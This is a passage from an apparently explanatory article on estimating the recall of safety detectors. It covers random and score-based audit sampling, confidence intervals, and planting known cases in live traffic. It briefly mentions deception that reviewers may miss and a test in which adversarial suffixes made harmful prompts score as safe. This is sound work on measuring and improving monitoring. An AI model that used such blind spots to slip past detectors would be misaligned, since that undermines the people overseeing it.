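Suppose reviewers find one miss in 10,000 inputs, and the developer knows from the flagged inputs that the detector catches four real cases per 10,000. Estimated recall is 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%, but the 95% interval for the number of misses runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000, so recall could be between 42% and 99%. If reviewers instead find ten misses in 100,000 inputs, the interval for recall narrows to about 69–89%.

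A small audit can still help, because recall is very unlikely to be near zero at this prevalence if reviewers find no misses in 10,000 inputs. But the prevalence is usually unknown, and a detector that flags nothing may be missing every case or may have had no cases to find. This inference also depends on reviewers recognising every miss, which is doubtful for deception.

### Choosing which inputs to review

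Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on inputs that scored just below the threshold. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer also has to sample lower-scoring inputs and weight each miss by the number of inputs it represents.

Suppose a detector leaves 990,000 inputs unflagged, 100 of which are misses. Reviewers have time for 10,000. They could choose them at random, or take 5,000 from the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged inputs and 5,000 from the rest:

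| Sampling method | Misses among the 10,000 highest-scoring | Expected misses found | Standard error of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any number | 1 | 99 |
| By score | 60 of 100 | 30 | 89 |
| By score | 95 of 100 | 48 | 33 |

In the middle row, reviewers find 30 times as many misses, but their estimate of the total is hardly more precise. This is because the other 40 misses are spread over 980,000 inputs, and each one the reviewers find adds 196 to the estimate. Sampling by score improves the estimate a lot only if nearly all misses have high scores. In Leong's test they did not, because the suffixes made harmful prompts score like safe ones.

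Sampling by score is still useful because it finds real missed cases, which developers can use for training and to estimate an upper limit on recall. If this detector caught 400 cases and reviewers estimate that it missed 60 in the high-scoring group alone, recall is probably no higher than about 87%. Developers could also select inputs that a second, differently built detector flags, which may find misses that the original detector scored very low. They should keep a random sample in either case, because both detectors may overlook the same attacks.

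### Planting known cases

A developer with too few real positives can plant test cases in live traffic and count how many the detector catches. Airports test security staff this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a detector flags 190 of 200 planted cases, its recall on planted cases is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91–98%. If 1 in 2,000 inputs is a real positive, a random audit would need about 400,000 inputs to get a similarly narrow interval.

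However, the planted cases are also synthetic and keep any artefacts of their construction even when mixed with real inputs, so recall on them may not match recall on real cases. For example, the bug detector of He and colleagues caught 91% of planted bugs but 35% of real ones.

Planted cases are more useful for detecting breakdowns and checking reviewers than for estimating recall. If the detector caught 95% of a fixed set of planted cases last month and catches 60% after a software update, something has probably gone wrong, even though neither figure is its recall in real use. A developer can also hide known positives among the unflagged inputs in an audit. If reviewers notice only 70% of these, each real miss they find should count as about 1.4, provided real misses are equally easy to recognise. Misses confirmed in earlier audits make better planted cases than invented ones, but they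 represent only the kinds of miss that someone has already found.
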